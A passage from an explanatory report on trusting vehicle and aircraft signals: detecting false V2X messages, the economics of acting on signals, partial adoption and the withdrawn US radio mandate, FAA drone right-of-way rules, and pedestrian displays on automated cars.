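3. Receivers use data only from trusted vehicles. If those disagree about an object, the receiver rejects the minority view.

In simulations of Boston traffic with 5 percent of vehicles misbehaving, the system let through 0.05 percent of bad messages and dropped 0.68 percent of good ones. With 20 percent misbehaving, it let through 0.27 percent of bad messages and dropped 2.8 percent of good ones. Half of the misbehaving vehicles had faulty sensors, and the other half switched between true and false data. In the main experiment, which also covered Berlin, the authority banned a misbehaving vehicle in less than 58 seconds on average.

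These rates depend on having many honest witnesses. Every vehicle in the main experiment could exchange messages, no messages were lost, and the malicious vehicles otherwise voted honestly. A van on a quiet road at night might have no neighbor to consult, or only one that is controlled by whoever sent the false signal.

### Detection rates on simulated lies

*VeReMi* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018) introduced the first public dataset for comparing detectors, made up of simulated vehicle messages with labels that show which are false. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (Sedar and Kalalas, 2026) used an extended version to compare two detectors. One learned by trial and error from sequences of messages, and the other used XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

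They scored the detectors by

F = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of false messages that the detector catches. A perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the scores with complete data and with a random 20 percent of the values missing.

| Kind of lie | Trial and error, complete | Trial and error, 20% missing | XGBoost, complete | XGBoost, 20% missing |
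|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same position every time | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| True position plus a fixed offset | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Random positions | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Random speeds | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| True data sent late | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

Late messages are hard to detect because everything in them was once true. Missing data most impairs detection of a car that repeatedly reports the same position, probably because the detector needs several readings in a row to establish that the position never changes.

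The study gives accuracy and F-scores but no separate false-alarm rate, so very different detectors could get the same scores. With complete data, the trial-and-error detector had an accuracy of 91 percent and an F-score of 0.82 on late messages. It may have missed about three lies in ten and raised no false alarms, or it may have caught every lie and rejected about one honest message in nine.

Sedar and Kalalas then tested attackers who filled gaps in the data with values chosen to look normal. These attackers knew only the averages and spread of ordinary data, yet they evaded the trial-and-error detector in 58 to 78 percent of attempts. The detector's overall accuracy stayed between 88 and 93 percent, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. XGBoost, usually the weaker detector when there was no attacker, missed at most 35 percent of attempts.

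### Why simulations may overstate performance

Misbehaving vehicles are probably far more common in simulated traffic than in real traffic. In the simulated dataset VeReMi, 30 percent of vehicles misbehave, according to *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024). Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of false messages and wrongly flags 5 percent of true ones. If 30 percent of messages are false, 89 percent of its alarms are correct. If only 1 in 1,000 messages is false, fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are correct, and drivers or software may learn to ignore them.

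Simulated lies can also be unusually easy to spot. *VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer dataset with 15 kinds of lie, including mirrored positions, reversed headings and pretended braking. It adds sensor errors and different driving styles, and uses separate parts of Ingolstadt for training and testing. Detectors did worse on it than on the extended VeReMi. The new dataset still counts a message as false only if it differs enough from the truth, so a detector is not penalized for missing small lies.

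A detector trained on labeled examples may recognize only the kinds of false signals in those examples. Kalogiannis, Hussain and Papadimitratos therefore trained a system called PAMPOS only on trips with truthful signals. It predicts a vehicle's next movement and flags large departures from the prediction, so a truthfully reported but unusual maneuver could also trigger an alarm.

Attackers may even want false alarms, because a detector that rejects honest messages helps them. *VehiGAN* reports about a 92 percent improvement in false-alarm rates under attacks that adapt to the detector. Its detector outperformed the methods it was compared with on 20 of 35 simulated kinds of misbehavior and performed similarly on the rest.

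The false claims in the newest VeReMi data were added to recorded messages afterward, so the data can't show whether missing one would have caused a crash. There is less evidence so far from real cars. IRT SystemX's *Demonstrate the resilience of mobility services on a real vehicle* (2025) describes work with Renault Ampere and others that includes misbehavior detection, but a demonstration can't establish how often a detector would fail in daily traffic.

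### Why a plan is harder to check than a position

A reported position is already right or wrong when the message arrives, but a plan concerns the future, so the receiver can test only whether the plan is possible. It can reject a plan that requires a van to brake harder than its tires allow, but a sender may also announce a possible plan that it does not intend to follow.

Suppose a van 60 m from a crossing is doing 50 km/h and announces that it will stop at the line. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 24 m to stop, so it can hold its speed for the first 2.6 seconds. During that time, radar can't distinguish a van that will stop from one that won't. By the time radar can show a difference, the van is 1.7 seconds from the line at 50 km/h.

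ETSI's 2024 study of joint maneuvers notes that once vehicles have agreed on a maneuver, their ordinary status messages show them carrying it out. These messages provide a check, but only after the maneuver has begun.

A receiver can compare an announced plan with its own prediction, but a surprising plan may be false or may contain information that the receiver lacked. An honest sender can also change its plan when a child runs into the road, so one broken announcement is weak evidence that the sender is dishonest. Receivers could record how often each sender does what it announces, but this is hard when vehicles change pseudonyms every few minutes.

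### When trusting a signal pays

Let b be the gain from acting on a true signal, c the loss from acting on a false one, and s the share of signals that are false. If ignoring a signal costs nothing, acting pays on average when

(1 − s)b > sc, or s < b / (b + c).

If c is 20 times b, the limit is 1/21, or 4.8 percent. Now add a check that catches 90 percent of false signals and wrongly rejects 5 percent of true ones. Acting on the signals that pass is worthwhile if

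0.95(1 − s)b > 0.10 · s · 20b,

which holds as long as s is below about 32 percent.

The check loses a twentieth of the gain from true signals by wrongly rejecting some of them. If fewer than about 0.28 percent of signals are false, this loss is larger than the losses the check prevents, and the receiver would do better on average to trust every signal. A low false alarm rate is therefore most important in ordinary traffic, when few signals are false, and a high catch rate is most important during an attack.

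The result also depends heavily on c, the harm from acting on a false signal, relative to b, the benefit of acting on a true one. If a true signal saves a few seconds and a false one can cause a serious crash, c might be 10,000 times b. The highest acceptable share of false signals is then 0.01 percent without the check and about 0.1 percent with it, so even a good detector would not justify relying on the signal alone.

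The average share of false signals can badly understate the danger, because an attacker chooses when to lie. Suppose a van receives 10,000 signals, of which 10 are false, and gains b from each true one. It usually loses 20b from a false signal, but loses 5,000b in the 100 cases where its view is blocked. If the false signals arrive at random, the expected loss is about 700b, against a gain of 9,990b from the true signals. If the attacker sends all ten when the van's view is blocked, the loss is 50,000b.

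An attacker can also experiment until a false signal passes the check. If every false signal then passes, the limit falls from 32 percent to 4.5 percent, slightly lower than with no check.

The calculation also treats each loss separately, although 1,000 vans running the same software may all act on the same lie at once. Over 1,000 days, one stranded van a day gives the same average as 1,000 stranded on a single day, but a city can tow one van a day far more easily than 1,000 at once. Checks may also fail together. Two checks that each miss 10 percent of lies would together miss 1 percent if they were independent, but they may still miss 10 percent if both rely on the same satellite signal.

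### Signals that can only add caution

Designers can avoid much of this risk with a rule that a signal may make an agent more cautious but never less. For speed, this means

v = min(v_sensors, v_signals),

where v_sensors is the highest speed that the vehicle's own sensors show to be safe, and v_signals is the highest speed that the messages allow. Under this rule, the car behind in Gaber and colleagues' crash would have stayed where it was, as long as its sensors detected the stopped car ahead.

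The rule also removes much of what makes signals useful. For example, the merging driver in the Michigan tests could no longer rely on the other car's announced plan when deciding to go first. Warnings of hidden hazards would still work, but cars could not rely on a message to follow more closely or cross a junction.

A forger can still stop traffic. Asavisanu and colleagues staged an attack on a car that was approaching a junction and relied on another vehicle to report what was in the first car's blind spot. The attacker faked a report of a car running the red light. This would make the approaching car slow down or stop, which could cause a queue or a rear-end collision. A transmitter that made 1,000 cars an hour stop for 15 seconds each would cause more than four hours of combined delay every hour.

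For some agents, it is also unclear which response is more cautious. An airliner can't stop in flight, and a false instruction to descend may take it toward the ground. A stand-on ship that turns to avoid a ship that isn't there may confuse a real one that expects it to hold its course.

*Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) tested a related principle, that aircraft should avoid aggressive maneuvers when the data is doubtful. The table shows results for two baselines under severe spoofing of satellite positioning, with 200 aircraft per square kilometer. A false clearance treats a dangerous path as safe, and a false conflict does the reverse.

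| Baseline | False clearances | False conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic planning only | 16,096 | 9,970 |
| Maneuvers in flight without messages between aircraft | 44,551 | 48,704 |

Reacting to bad data was therefore worse than not reacting. A third controller exchanged messages and held back when data seemed unreliable. Across a range of conditions, it had 8,478 fewer false clearances than the second baseline (95 percent interval: 4,650 to 12,305) and 9,738 fewer false conflicts (5,334 to 14,143). This controller differed from the baseline in both its messages and its safeguards, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from holding back.

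### Limiting the damage from one sender

A less drastic rule lets an unconfirmed signal slow a vehicle only to a speed from which it can stop within the distance its own sensors cover. Suppose a van can see 10 m of clear road, reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². It can stop within that distance from about 30 km/h. If the signal is false, driving a 50 m approach at 30 km/h instead of 50 km/h delays the van by 2.4 seconds, plus the time lost speeding up again, but the van avoids a full stop.

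Vehicles that depend on messages need a safe way to stop relying on them. Ghiro, Pezzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Physics joins AI*, combine a learned detector with checks of physical consistency. They also propose a procedure for safely breaking up a platoon when its members receive suspicious messages, so that each vehicle returns to driving on its own.

Systems that serve many vehicles can cap each sender's influence. If each unconfirmed car could extend a green light by at most 2 seconds, a single false message would do much less harm than in the attack on I-SIG. But a car with 20 valid pseudonym certificates could extend the light by 40 seconds, so the cap must apply per vehicle rather than per certificate.

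CATS links votes to each vehicle's permanent identity, which only the authority knows. A vehicle can vote against only one other vehicle in a given period, and a ban requires negative votes in two separate 20-second windows. An attacker therefore needs two vehicles to ban one honest vehicle, and the victim returns before either can cast another negative vote.

Trust scores can also reduce a liar's influence. In one scheme that ETSI describes, each sender starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and gains trust much more slowly than it loses it. If a good message added 0.01 and a bad one subtracted 0.1, ten good messages would make up for one bad one. A vehicle sending ten status messages a second could regain the lost trust in one second, so a scheme that scored those messages would need to limit how fast trust can recover.

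### Making lies unprofitable

Suppose a lie gains its sender g, an authority catches a share q of lies, and the fine is F. Lying doesn't pay on average if

qF > g.

In the earlier example, an ordinary delivery van gained 0.5 points by falsely claiming urgency. If the authority catches 1 lie in 50, the fine must exceed 25 points to deter this lie. But if the authority also wrongly fined 1 in 10 honest claims, an urgent van would expect to lose 2.5 points per claim, which is all it gains by claiming urgency. Heavy fines therefore require a very low false-alarm rate.

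CATS penalizes a vehicle by banning it, and each ban is longer than the last. The owner can end a ban early and clear the vehicle's record if the vehicle passes an inspection. This is useful because many false messages come from broken sensors, which a fine would not repair. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024), from an association of car and telecommunications companies, similarly proposes matching the remedy to the severity of the misbehavior, with options such as software updates and certificate restrictions.

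Payments can remove the reason to exaggerate without anyone having to detect a lie. In an auction format that the economist William Vickrey analyzed in 1961, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. At the crossing, each van would bid what going first is worth to it. If an urgent van bids 5 and an ordinary van bids 1, the urgent van goes first and pays 1. The ordinary van could win by bidding 6, but it would then pay 5 for something worth 1 to it. Bidding less than the true value doesn't help either, because a van's bid determines whether it wins, not how much it pays if it does.

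The money must go to a third party, such as the city, because a losing van that received it would gain by raising its bid to just below the winner's. The auction also favors rich firms, as a fixed fee does. It works only for claims about how much going first is worth to the sender, so it gives a van no reason to report its position truthfully.

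## Agents and people who do not send signals

Checks on signals do not help with vehicles and people that send none. Older cars have no V2X radio, some aircraft have no transmitter, and most pedestrians carry neither. A signaling standard has to work while the majority still send no signals.

### The arithmetic of partial adoption

If a share p of vehicles have compatible radios and vehicles meet at random, the chance that both vehicles in a pair are equipped is p². The share of pairs that can exchange signals is therefore 9 percent at 30 percent adoption and 81 percent at 90 percent adoption.

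A buyer's radio is useful only in the share p of encounters where the other vehicle also has one, so the first buyers gain almost nothing. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2016) valued the crashes that radio warnings would prevent at $54.7 to $74.0 billion a year once every car had them. Spread over about 305 million vehicles, that is $179 to $243 per vehicle each year, roughly the one-time cost of the equipment. But if the benefit rises in proportion to the number of other equipped vehicles, a buyer at 5 percent adoption gets only $9 to $12 a year.

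Each radio purchase also protects everyone who already has a radio, but the buyer receives nothing for this. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017) calls this a network externality and argues that without a mandate, too few vehicles might ever have radios.

Vehicles don't really meet at random, which can help early adopters. If a tenth of a country's vehicles have radios and all of them are in one city, nearly every encounter in that city is between equipped vehicles.

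Roadside units also help, because a vehicle with a radio can receive their messages even if no other vehicle has one. When 10 percent of vehicles have radios, a traffic light can send its timing to one vehicle in ten, but only one pair of vehicles in a hundred can communicate with each other. A roadside unit with a camera can also report vehicles that have no radio.

Equipped vehicles can do the same by sharing what their own sensors detect. Suppose a hidden car is approaching an equipped van, and k other vehicles can see it. The van learns about the car if the car or at least one of the others is equipped, which has probability

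1 − (1 − p)ᵏ⁺¹.

| Share equipped | Random pairs that can exchange signals | Hidden cars the van hears from directly | Hidden cars it learns about if three others can see each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 34% |
| 30% | 9% | 30% | 76% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 81% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

The last column assumes that every equipped vehicle has working sensors and that no messages are lost.

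### The American plan to require radios

In December 2016, NHTSA proposed requiring all new cars and light trucks to have radios that send and receive Basic Safety Messages. Half of new vehicles would have needed one in the first year, expected to be 2021, and all by the third.

The proposal did not require any software to use the messages. NHTSA assumed that carmakers would voluntarily add two warnings, one about crossing traffic at intersections and one about oncoming traffic during a left turn. Let d be the share of vehicles with radios and a the share that also have the warnings. NHTSA's formulas for the share of crashes in which a warning could work then simplify to

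crossing traffic: a(2d − a), and left turns: ad.

The first is larger because either driver can prevent a crossing crash, so only one car needs the warning, as long as the other has a radio. A left-turn crash can be prevented only if the turning car has the warning.

| Year | Vehicles with radios | Vehicles with warnings | Crossing crashes covered | Left-turn crashes covered | Deaths prevented that year |
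|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 27.4% | 5.2% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 23–31 |
| 2030 | 55.8% | 33.7% | 26.2% | 18.8% | 244–332 |
| 2035 | 77.6% | 61.0% | 57.5% | 47.4% | 547–751 |
| 2040 | 90.8% | 81.2% | 81.6% | 73.7% | 789–1,087 |
| 2060 | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% | 987–1,365 |

Even a mandate works slowly, because people keep their cars for so long. The chance that two randomly chosen vehicles both had radios would not have reached 50% until 2034, the mandate's fourteenth year.

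NHTSA expected the warnings, at full adoption, to prevent 439,000 to 615,000 crashes a year, or 8 to 11 percent of the 5.5 million that police recorded annually, and 3 to 4 percent of deaths. When the U.S. Department of Transportation announced the proposal, it said that vehicle and roadside radios could prevent or reduce the severity of up to 80 percent of crashes not involving impaired drivers. That figure includes communication with roadside equipment and crashes that would still happen but do less damage, so it is not an estimate of the effect of the two warnings.

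The estimates depend heavily on two assumptions:

- **Effectiveness.** Computer simulations suggested that the crossing warning would prevent 43 to 56 percent of the relevant crashes and the left-turn warning 37 to 63 percent.
- **Voluntary adoption.** NHTSA assumed that none of the first year's new cars would have the warnings, but that all would by the eighth year. It based this on how quickly carmakers had offered collision and lane-departure warnings, and on an estimated cost of about $1 for each warning once a car had a radio.

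NHTSA expected total benefits to overtake total costs between 2029 and 2032. Its proposal gives a cost of $2.2 to $5.0 billion for the thirtieth year, but that range runs from the cheapest year of the whole period to the most expensive. In the accompanying analysis, the thirtieth-year cost is $3.9 to $4.8 billion.

Self-driving cars could also reduce the benefit of warning human drivers. In two deliberately optimistic scenarios, NHTSA assumed that such cars would prevent every crash caused by driver error. The number of crashes left for the warnings to prevent fell by half by 2041 in one scenario and by about 2046 in the other.

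NHTSA withdrew the proposal in November 2023. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2023), most organizations that commented supported a mandate, while most individuals objected, citing hacking, privacy and sensitivity to radio waves. NHTSA attributed the withdrawal to changes in the rules for vehicle radios. In 2020, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had opened 45 of the 75 megahertz reserved for vehicles to unlicensed devices. It also required most of the remaining 30 to switch from the Wi-Fi-based radios in NHTSA's proposal to a cellular technology called C-V2X. NHTSA concluded that it would need significant new analysis before deciding whether any standard was appropriate.

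This left the choice to carmakers, and later federal steps have supported voluntary use. In 2024, the Department of Transportation published a national deployment plan, and the FCC adopted final rules for C-V2X that gave operators about two years to shut down the older radios. Some services may not need a dedicated radio. SAE International's *Analysis of Network V2X-Based Services and Opportunities for Standardization* (2026) examines sending V2X messages over ordinary mobile networks. This approach could reach more vehicles sooner, but it depends on network coverage.

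### Europe and China

Europe has no mandate either. In 2019, the European Commission proposed rules that favored Wi-Fi-based radios, but the member states rejected them. Volkswagen still included these radios as standard equipment in many versions of the Golf it launched that year. Motorway operators in Germany and Austria have added compatible transmitters, for example to trailers that warn of roadworks. A Golf driver can therefore benefit from the radio even where few other cars have one.

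China chose the cellular technology and reserved 20 megahertz for it in 2018. Its government has put more emphasis on equipping roads, and in 2024 it selected 20 pilot areas for systems that connect vehicles, roadside equipment and cloud computers. Ford and Buick were among the first brands to sell compatible cars there. Starting with roadside units makes sense because their value grows with p instead of p², but a city has to pay for them before many cars can use them.

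The European and Chinese radios can't communicate directly. This matters little between continents, because cars in Munich don't meet cars in Wuhan. Within one market it would be costly. If 30 percent of vehicles had radios, split evenly between two incompatible types, the share of pairs that could communicate would fall from 9 percent to

2 × 0.15² = 4.5 percent.

### Priority for aircraft that broadcast

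Regulators can make a signal useful to its first adopters by giving right of way to those who send it. In August 2025, the FAA proposed this for encounters between crewed aircraft and drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. Under existing US rules, small drones give way to all crewed aircraft. Among crewed aircraft, the one that is easier to maneuver generally gives way, so an airplane gives way to a glider and a glider to a balloon.

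Under the proposal, which FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) summarizes, these drones would have right of way over a crewed aircraft unless it

- broadcasts its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative device,
- is in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C),
- is taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport, or
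- is over an area in the highest category of population density.

A pilot who installed a transmitter would immediately gain priority over all these drones, even if no other pilot had one. AIN (2026) reports that Reliable Robotics, a company developing automated aircraft, welcomed this and suggested rebates to help pilots buy the equipment.

The drones themselves would not broadcast ADS-B. They would avoid one another through a separate traffic service that does not work with air traffic control's technology, according to an Experimental Aircraft Association analysis quoted in General Aviation News (2025). A pilot without a transmitter would therefore have to give way to a drone they could detect only by eye.

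The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025) considers this unrealistic. It cites a 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, which estimated that pilots would spot a small drone less than half the time in every case it modeled, and well under 10 percent of the time for drones like those hobbyists fly. An airplane at 100 knots covers about 640 m in the 12.5 seconds that FAA guidance allows to see and avoid another aircraft. At that distance, a drone 1 m wide looks about as wide as 1 mm does at arm's length.

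Suppose a crop duster meets a delivery drone over farmland:

| Crop duster's transmitter | Who must give way | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The drone | The drone misses the signal. |
| Not fitted | The crop duster | The pilot does not see the drone. |
| Failed without warning | The crop duster, though its pilot expects the drone to | Neither gives way. |

In the last two cases the drone might not detect the crop duster either. The proposal would require drones to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA has since asked whether transmitters should have to alert the pilot when they fail. Such an alert would address the third case but not the second.

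AOPA raises several other objections:

- Drones can often stop and hover, so they can give way more easily than an airplane can.
- Crop dusters, seaplanes, police aircraft and others often fly below 500 feet, and many of them do so outside Class B and C airspace.
- ADS-B is less reliable at low altitude, where terrain can block the signal to ground stations. (A nearby drone could receive the signal directly, so this matters less here than it does for air traffic control.)
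- Drone operators are the newcomers, so they should pay for equipment to detect everyone else.

Supporters of broadcasting reply that equipment for detecting aircraft that do not broadcast is expensive and that its safety value is unproven. Some think the only workable solution is to require transmitters on crewed aircraft at low altitude. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B below 500 feet but did not propose it because of the cost to pilots. Many commenters were interested in cheaper portable devices, and the FAA asked whether these could keep their users anonymous.

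Both sides want more aircraft to send signals. AOPA supports wider use of transmitters but opposes making right of way depend on them. The business aviation group NBAA wants all airspace users to be electronically visible, although its members also worried about giving drones priority. The sides disagree mainly about who must give way when a crewed aircraft sends no signal. Making the pilot responsible gives the pilot a reason to buy a transmitter, but until the pilot buys one, avoiding a collision depends on the person least able to see the other aircraft. Requiring drones to detect silent aircraft everywhere would avoid relying on the pilot, but drone operators would have to pay for it.

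Tying priority to ADS-B also gives people more reason to forge its unsigned messages, because a phantom airplane could make delivery drones give way.

The FAA's Part 108 rule is late. A presidential order had set a deadline of 1 February 2026, according to DroneXL (2026), which calls right of way the rule's most contested provision. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way, and in January the FAA reopened the comment period for two weeks to ask about it again. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July. Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026.

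### Lamps that mark automated driving

Pedestrians can't receive vehicle messages without a suitable device, so some carmakers want cars to signal to them with light. The simplest signal is a lamp that shows when software is driving. In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had approved turquoise lamps for this purpose. Turquoise is easy to distinguish from traffic lights and emergency lights.

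The lamp is a form of status sharing. It shows a police officer why the person in the driver's seat may be looking at a screen, but it does not show a pedestrian whether the car will stop. It could also lead people to step out in front of cars they expect to brake, much as skippers might cut in front of a marked autonomous ship.

### Displays that announce yielding

An external display can show that a car is yielding, which is intent sharing. Designers have tried text, symbols, moving lights and paths projected on the ground. Text is often the easiest to understand. In a 2019 virtual-reality experiment with 28 people, Koen de Clercq and colleagues compared the word "WALK" with a smiley, a moving light bar and front brake lights, and participants found the text the least ambiguous. But text works only for people who can read the language, and a word such as "GO" does not make clear whether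 the car or the pedestrian should go.

*Wait or cross?* (2026) summarizes a virtual-reality experiment by Bindschädel and colleagues (2021), in which 51 people crossed a one-lane road in front of automated cars. They crossed earlier and felt safer when the cars had displays. When only some cars had displays, people became more cautious around those without them. Partial adoption can therefore change how people treat cars without displays, because they may take a missing display to mean that the car won't stop.

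*Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025) tested cars that projected their planned paths onto the ground, with 19 participants, judging by the reported statistics. Participants trusted the cars more with the projections (p < 0.001). Without them, some mistook a car stopping to yield for one that had broken down. But when a car changed what it was doing, which is when pedestrians most need the information, nine participants had trouble reading the projections quickly.

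More trust is useful only if the display is right. In a 2020 study, Anees Kaleefathullah and colleagues had 60 people each make 50 crossings in a room-sized simulator. When the car was yielding, a display lit up a second before the car began to brake for one group, and a second after for the other. In two of the crossings, the display lit up but the car did not yield.

The first time the display failed, 35 percent of participants walked into the road (95 percent interval, 24 to 48 percent). In normal trials, people who saw the display before the car braked crossed earlier than those who saw it during braking, but the two groups did not differ significantly when the display failed. With only about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Even so, delaying the display until the car is braking does not seem to be enough to stop people from relying on the display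 alone.

People may also regain trust quickly after a failure. In 2019, Kai Holländer and colleagues had 18 people cross a street in virtual reality and showed one group false displays. Participants' trust started high, fell sharply after a false message, and soon recovered. Virtual traffic could not hurt anyone, so people may have taken risks that they would avoid on a real street. But years of accurate displays could build more trust than an hour in a laboratory.

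A truthful display can mislead too. On a street with two lanes in the same direction, a car in the near lane may signal that it is yielding while another car approaches in the far lane. A pedestrian who reads the message as "safe to cross" could step in front of the second car. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) uses eye tracking in virtual reality to study how displays interfere with crossing on such streets. Drivers and cyclists can also see messages meant for pedestrians, and *eHMI for All* (2026) tests displays on all three groups. A display that describes only what the car is doing, such as "stopping", is safer in this respect than one that gives people instructions.

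Automated cars may not need a display in most encounters with pedestrians. In a 2016 field study, Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues at Stanford University hid a car's driver in a costume that looked like a car seat, so the car looked empty. People generally behaved as they would around any other car, except when it moved unexpectedly. An automated car that brakes early and firmly gives pedestrians a signal they already understand, much as a ship signals to other ships by making a large turn.
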